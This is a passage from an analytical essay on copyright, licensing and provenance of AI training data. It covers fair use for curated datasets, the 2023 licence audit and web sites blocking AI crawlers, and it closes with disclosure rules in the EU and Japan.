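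However, many curated datasets are not for sale. A university that gives its dataset away for any use loses nothing when a company trains on it. In reply, Mahari and Longpre point to datasets whose licences forbid commercial use, which made up nearly a quarter of those in the 2023 audit. They think it "possible" that these creators would allow commercial use for a fee. The licences alone can't confirm this, since a creator might forbid commercial use on principle or because the underlying material came with the same restriction. Mahari and Longpre also expect the economic harm to be greatest when the dataset's creator is a for-profit business.

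Their argument that a licensing market could work in practice is stronger. Meta gave up on licensing books partly because it would have had to deal with so many individual authors. There are relatively few curated datasets, so a developer could realistically approach the creators of those it wants. The fourth fair use factor covers potential markets as well as existing ones, so a creator who has never sold a licence could still show harm, although evidence of an actual buyer would make that much easier.

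### What models learn from curated datasets

Mahari and Longpre's remaining premise is that models learn to "emulate more expressive elements" from curated data. For example, a developer who finetunes a model on thousands of clear, friendly explanations uses them for the quality of their writing.

But copyright does not protect a tone, a format or a general style, such as writing politely or answering in numbered steps. Data on which of two answers people prefer contains even less expression of its own, because the model learns something closer to a fact about people's tastes. A model trained on a curated dataset may therefore take nothing that the dataset's creators own, even if its answers resemble the examples.

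One reply is that the developer still has to copy the full text of the examples to teach the model their style, and fair use depends on that copying as well as on what the model retains. Chhabria's reasoning in *Kadrey* offers some support, since he thought models learn from authors' word choice and syntax. But he was discussing ordinary books, so his reasoning also weakens the distinction between pretraining and curated data, and Meta still won. This premise probably adds little to a dataset creator's case, and Mahari and Longpre's conclusion doesn't need it.

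### Who owns what in SQuAD

Even if all four premises hold, they apply only to what the dataset's creators added. SQuAD, a question-answering dataset built on Wikipedia, contains work by at least three groups of people. It draws on only 536 articles, with an average of over 180 questions per article.

| Part of SQuAD | Who made it | Original purpose | Likely copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | Wikipedia's contributors | Informing readers | Full protection, with a public licence |
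| Questions | Paid online workers | Training and testing AI | Uncertain for short, factual questions |
| Answers | Workers, who marked words in the paragraph | Training and testing AI | Little or none in the answer itself |
| Selection and pairing | Stanford researchers | Training and testing AI | Thin |

The researchers own the rights in the questions only if the workers transferred them, for example through the terms of the job. Anyone who wants to enforce those rights would have to establish this first.

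Mahari and Longpre's argument about purpose applies to the questions and their pairing with the paragraphs, but not to the paragraphs themselves. A developer could therefore have a good fair use defence for training on the paragraphs and a poor one for the rest. In practice this would not help the developer much, because the dataset is valuable for its questions, and the paragraphs are available from Wikipedia.

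The researchers' own copying of the paragraphs also raises a copyright question. Wikipedia's licence allows reuse with credit and on the same terms, so SQuAD's creators did not need fair use as long as they complied. But other datasets are built on news articles or books that have no such licence. Mahari and Longpre give two reasons why building a dataset may be harder to defend than pretraining a model. A curated dataset usually draws on fewer and less varied sources, so each one contributes more. The dataset also often contains verbatim excerpts, whereas training turns the text into model weights.

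The argument about verbatim excerpts is less convincing after *Warhol*, which made purpose more important than how much the work has changed. A judge who followed Chhabria's approach to Meta's downloads would treat building the dataset as a step towards training and assess both by their final purpose. The excerpts matter more once the researchers publish the dataset, because anyone can then read the original text in it without going to the source.

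*Ross* supports the authors' caution about building datasets. LegalEase's memos were a curated dataset of questions, passages and labels, with the headnotes as source material, like the Wikipedia paragraphs in SQuAD. The memos were used with permission, but Thomson Reuters won because LegalEase's writers had copied its headnotes, and the courts did not treat the memos as a new work with a separate, transformative purpose. However, the memos were made to help Ross compete with Thomson Reuters, while a set of reading-comprehension questions does not compete with an encyclopedia. Researchers who turn news articles into questions would have a better defence than Ross did, unless their dataset helps to train a product that people use instead of reading the news.

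## Licences, provenance records and legal risk

If developers usually need permission to train on a curated dataset, they have to know what its licence allows. This was hard to determine in 2023. Developers often find datasets through GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, but these sites listed no licence for about 70% of the datasets in that year's audit.

### How the audit traced licences

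Mahari and colleagues first gathered every licence reported for a dataset on those three sites, in the paper that introduced it or in a larger collection that included it. An annotator then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had given to the data itself, and ignored licences that covered only the accompanying code. A label on Hugging Face counted only if the creators had uploaded it themselves. If a dataset had several licences, the annotator applied the strictest version of each condition. If the annotator found no licence from the creators, they marked the licence "unspecified".

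This work cut the share of unspecified licences to about 30%. Another 46% of the datasets had licences that allowed commercial use, and 23% had licences that limited them to non-commercial or academic use. The auditors' counts also show how far the sites' labels differed from what the creators had chosen:

| Site | No licence listed | Label too permissive | Datasets labelled for commercial use | Of these, creators' terms restrict commercial use |
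|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% | 519 | 58 |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% | 462 | 122 |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% | 351 | 7 |

The rate of over-permissive labels, 16% to 29%, is less serious than it sounds because it includes datasets for which a site listed no licence although the creators had restricted commercial use. A careful developer would have avoided those. Labels that allow commercial use when the creators forbade it are more dangerous. Papers with Code had only 7 of these, but Hugging Face had 122, about a quarter of all the datasets it labelled for commercial use. For another 164 datasets with such a label on Hugging Face, the annotators found no licence from the creators. The auditors think contributors to these sites often mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data. When the journal version of the audit appeared, Mahari told MIT News that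 confusion about where data came from creates "a serious transparency issue".

The 23% figure depends on the auditors' decision to count OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, although the terms are a contract that forbids building competing models. Those terms made up 12.3% of the licences in the audit, so they may account for as many as half of the restricted datasets. This weakens Mahari and Longpre's suggestion that creators of restricted datasets might sell commercial rights. The restriction on a dataset built with OpenAI's models comes from OpenAI, so the dataset's creator may have no such rights to sell.

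A developer who used only commercially licensed data would also have had less variety. According to Mahari and colleagues, the restricted datasets covered an average of 3.4 tasks each, against 1.7 for the commercial ones, and included much of the material for creative writing, brainstorming and mathematics. Restrictions were also becoming more common, applying to 61% of the datasets released in 2023, compared with an average of 20% in earlier years. But creators were attaching licences much more often. Only 12% of the 2023 datasets lacked one, whereas most did before 2022.

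### Why a correct label can still leave doubt

The auditors recorded the licences that creators stated for their datasets, but did not check whether the creators had the right to grant them. For example, a permissive licence on a set of questions about news articles does not cover the articles themselves unless the publishers agreed.

Many of the licences are also poorly suited to data. Lawyers wrote most open-source licences for software, where it is fairly clear what counts as a modified version of a program. Apache and Creative Commons licences set conditions for "derivative" or "adapted" works, and Mahari and colleagues say it is unclear whether a trained model is one. The most common licence in the audit, at 15.7%, was a Creative Commons licence with a share-alike clause. That clause applies to a model only if the model is an adaptation of its training data, in which case a developer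 who trains on such a dataset and then distributes the model may have to offer it on the same terms.

Share-alike clauses also make it harder to combine datasets. Around three in ten licences in the audit had one. If two datasets have different share-alike licences, no single licence for the combined data can satisfy both. The auditors found this problem in several large collections, including Longpre's own Flan Collection of 450 datasets. People who repackage data often replace the original terms with stricter or looser ones, though they have no power to loosen the terms on somebody else's work.

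The auditors argue that developers can often treat datasets with no licence as commercially usable, depending on the country and how much risk they will accept, because the creators have imposed no conditions. This advice is hard to reconcile with the auditors' own legal argument, because a creator who says nothing has not given permission, and the auditors think fair use is unlikely to cover training on curated data.

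Some lawyers and researchers have proposed licences written for AI, including a version of the MIT licence that requires separate permission for training. In 2023 most dataset creators still used conventional licences.

### Data written by AI models

Ownership is harder to settle when a model wrote part of the dataset. For the ExpertQA dataset, researchers asked experts in 32 fields to write questions about their subjects. Several language models answered the questions and cited sources, and the experts then rated the answers. Mahari and Longpre ask what rights the researchers and the cited authors have in the result, but they leave the question open.

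An expert's question may be original enough for copyright, but a rating on a scale almost certainly isn't. Mahari and Longpre note that the law may not protect what a model writes, in which case anyone could copy the longest passages in the dataset. An author has no claim when a model merely cites their article, because a citation doesn't copy the article's text, but they might have one if the model's answer reproduced whole passages.

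Dataset creators used OpenAI's models to annotate about 12% of the datasets in the 2023 audit. OpenAI's terms at the time forbade customers from using the output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI". Contract terms like these generally bind only the parties who agreed to them, whereas copyright binds everyone, including a stranger who downloads a copy.

Suppose a university group uses OpenAI's service to write 50,000 answers and publishes them, and a start-up then trains a rival chatbot on them. The start-up built the competing model, but only the group agreed to OpenAI's terms. Mahari and colleagues think the group might have breached its contract by publishing the answers, since it could foresee how others would use them. OpenAI would find it harder to sue the start-up, because it would need either a copyright in the answers, which is doubtful, or another legal theory, such as unfair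 competition or misappropriation.

Some developers paid little attention to these terms. The makers of WizardCoder, a programming model, licensed it for commercial use although they had trained it on output from OpenAI. Mahari and Longpre expect that strict enforcement would reduce competition, because it would let developers stop others from training on their models' output. They suggest that the law could instead require dataset creators to disclose when a model wrote their annotations. This would also help developers, since some research indicates that training on AI-written text makes models worse.

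### Websites that block AI crawlers

Scraped text often has no licence to look up. The nearest equivalents are a website's terms of service and its robots.txt, a file listing the pages that automated crawlers should avoid. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues examined how both changed on about 14,000 web domains between January 2016 and April 2024. The domains came from C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public training collections derived from Common Crawl. The researchers took the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to each collection, nearly 4,000 after removing duplicates, and added 10,000 at random. They recovered monthly copies of each site's rules from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

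Restrictions rose sharply from mid-2023, just after OpenAI and Google introduced named AI crawlers that sites could block. Within a year, the share of text in the three collections that came from sites fully blocking at least one AI organisation's crawler rose from about 1% to 5–7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to 20–33%. News sites led the change, and by April 2024 nearly 45% of the text from large news sites was behind a full block. Terms of service affected even more text, restricting the use of 45–55% of the total in some way.

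The robots.txt figures overstate what any one developer lost, because a site counts as restricted if it blocks even one organisation on the researchers' list. In C4's largest sources, full blocks covered 25.9% of the text for OpenAI, 13.3% for Anthropic and 4.1% for Meta. Some of this difference probably arose because site owners did not know which crawlers to name. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of websites had blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", two names that Anthropic does not recognise, but had left its actual crawler unblocked.

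Mahari and his co-authors describe robots.txt as not legally enforceable, although major search engines respect it. Terms of service are a legal agreement and may give a site owner grounds to sue, but most crawlers ignore them. Neither settles the copyright question in the United States, where fair use needs no permission and failing to block crawlers does not grant a licence. Site owners also often do not own the copyright in the content they host. A forum, for example, can block or admit AI companies without asking the members who wrote the posts.

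A rightsholder's objection carries more weight in the European Union. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025) quotes the US Copyright Office's account of the European rules, under which the text and data mining exception covers commercial developers only if they respect copyright owners' opt-outs. How those opt-outs will work in practice remains disputed.

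*Consent in Crisis* also offers some evidence on market harm. The researchers used a model to classify 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT. News sites supplied nearly 40% of the text in C4's largest sources, but fewer than 1% of the conversations were about news. The researchers rightly warn against reading this as a stronger case for fair use, because WildChat's users reached ChatGPT through a site for technical people and the conversations end in May 2024. The result also helps developers more against newspapers than against novelists. In over 30% of the conversations, users asked for stories, role-play, poems or other creative writing, which is closer to the flood of competing books that worried Judge Chhabria in *Kadrey*.

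### Provenance records in court

Records of where training data came from would help copyright owners prove infringement. In their ICML position paper, Longpre and colleagues point out that a claim depends on the defendant's access to the work, so the owner needs to know which datasets a developer used and what they contained. Book authors can use a searchable database from The Atlantic, mentioned by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, to check whether Books3 includes their work. Someone who wrote dialogues for a finetuning dataset may have no way to find out whether a developer used them, since the companies behind ChatGPT and other popular systems don't reveal their training data.

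The position paper argues for a common standard for such records. Each record would list a dataset's sources, its licences, any limits on use that creators had set, and the people or models that produced it. Software could read these records and merge them when somebody combined datasets, immediately showing any conflicts between licences. The Data Provenance Initiative's online tool already does part of this by letting developers filter the audited datasets by licence, leave out those that contain OpenAI output and generate a summary of the rest. But experts have to check the entries by hand, so the tool covers far fewer datasets than Hugging Face does.

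Developers need to know the licences and provenance of their data before they start training, because they have no reliable way to remove a particular work from a finished model. A company that learns after training that it used a restricted dataset may have to choose between accepting the legal risk and paying to train the model again.

Good provenance records also make a company easier to sue. Longpre and colleagues write that "perverse incentives" discourage companies from revealing their data. A company that publishes a full list of its datasets gives evidence to potential plaintiffs, while a rival that discloses nothing may never be sued. After Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, few legal departments will take that risk lightly. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that lawmakers consider a safe harbour, some form of legal protection, for organisations that give regulators and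 the public the necessary information.

They don't specify what the protection would cover, and the idea could easily undermine the rest of their programme. If disclosure protected a developer from all copyright claims, it could train on a dataset in breach of the licence, disclose this and owe the creator nothing. Dataset licences would then be unenforceable against any developer that made the disclosure. A limit on damages would be easier to reconcile with enforceable licences. Creators could still claim a reasonable fee, and developers would have less to fear from disclosure. But the limit would have to be low enough to make disclosing more attractive than not disclosing.

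### Disclosure rules and policy

The European Union's AI Act makes some disclosure compulsory. According to Longpre and colleagues, developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models) must provide a summary of the copyright-protected data they trained on, and high-risk AI systems require fuller information about their datasets. Developers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the opt-outs.

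A summary gives much less detail than the records that the position paper proposes. Newspaper publishers might learn from it that a developer had scraped news sites, but it need not include enough detail for the creator of a small dialogue dataset to find out whether the developer had used that dataset, or under which licence. The name and version of each dataset would be more useful than a general description for the claims that Mahari and Longpre care most about.

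Japan's law comes closer to Mahari and Longpre's distinction between scraped and purpose-made data. It has a broad exception that allows developers to copy works for AI training. According to a Copyright Office account reproduced by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the exception does not cover copying a protected database for data analysis if licences for that use are already on the market. The Japanese rule depends on whether a licence is for sale, while Mahari and Longpre's argument depends mostly on why the creator made the data, but both protect people who sell datasets to AI developers. A free academic dataset with a non-commercial licence would probably get less protection from the Japanese rule.

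Within days of the 2023 audit's release, Dincer and colleagues of the Knowing Machines project cited its findings on missing and mistaken licences in their comment to the US Copyright Office. They argued that "blanket assumptions" about how easily developers could license large datasets might be wrong, a point the audit's authors might not have chosen to support. Their own work on LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion images that developers used to train Stable Diffusion, also supported this argument, because the licence field was empty in 99.7% of entries.

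Mahari and Longpre conclude nearly the opposite about curated datasets, which they think developers can realistically license. The two positions are partly compatible, since LAION-5B is scraped data and far larger than any curated dataset. But the audit covered curated datasets, and specialists still could not find a licence for three in ten of them.

### The burden on small developers

A duty to license and document training data could favour the largest companies. Checking a dataset's history costs a start-up roughly as much as it costs Google, which already employs the lawyers to do it. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that an "overly onerous" standard could impose excessive costs on researchers and developers with few resources and so benefit large corporations.

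Mahari and Longpre rely here on the number of curated datasets being small, and the audit's figures allow a rough check. Of its 1,858 datasets, 856 already allowed commercial use. A commercial developer might need to approach the creators of the other 1,000 or so, which would be a lot of work for a company of five people. Many creators are academics who may have changed jobs, and some could not grant full rights because their data contains other people's text or a model's output. A small developer would more likely use the datasets that already allow commercial use and license a handful of others.

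Shared provenance records would make licence checks cheaper, because developers could use published results instead of tracing each dataset's licence again. This would help a start-up more than a company with its own legal team. Mahari and Longpre also argue that creators will share more data if they can enforce their licences, which would help smaller developers compete. That depends on which licences creators choose. A non-commercial licence excludes start-ups as well as OpenAI, and a start-up is less able to pay people to write replacement data.

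Website restrictions aimed at AI companies can similarly shut out academic researchers. Some site owners block every crawler because they cannot keep track of the names of AI companies' crawlers, and others block Common Crawl and the Internet Archive to stop AI developers from getting the sites' text from those archives. Longpre and colleagues note that more than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl, many of them unrelated to commercial AI. A large company that loses access to a news site can offer to pay for it, as Meta once considered doing for books, but a university researcher who relied on the free archive usually can't.
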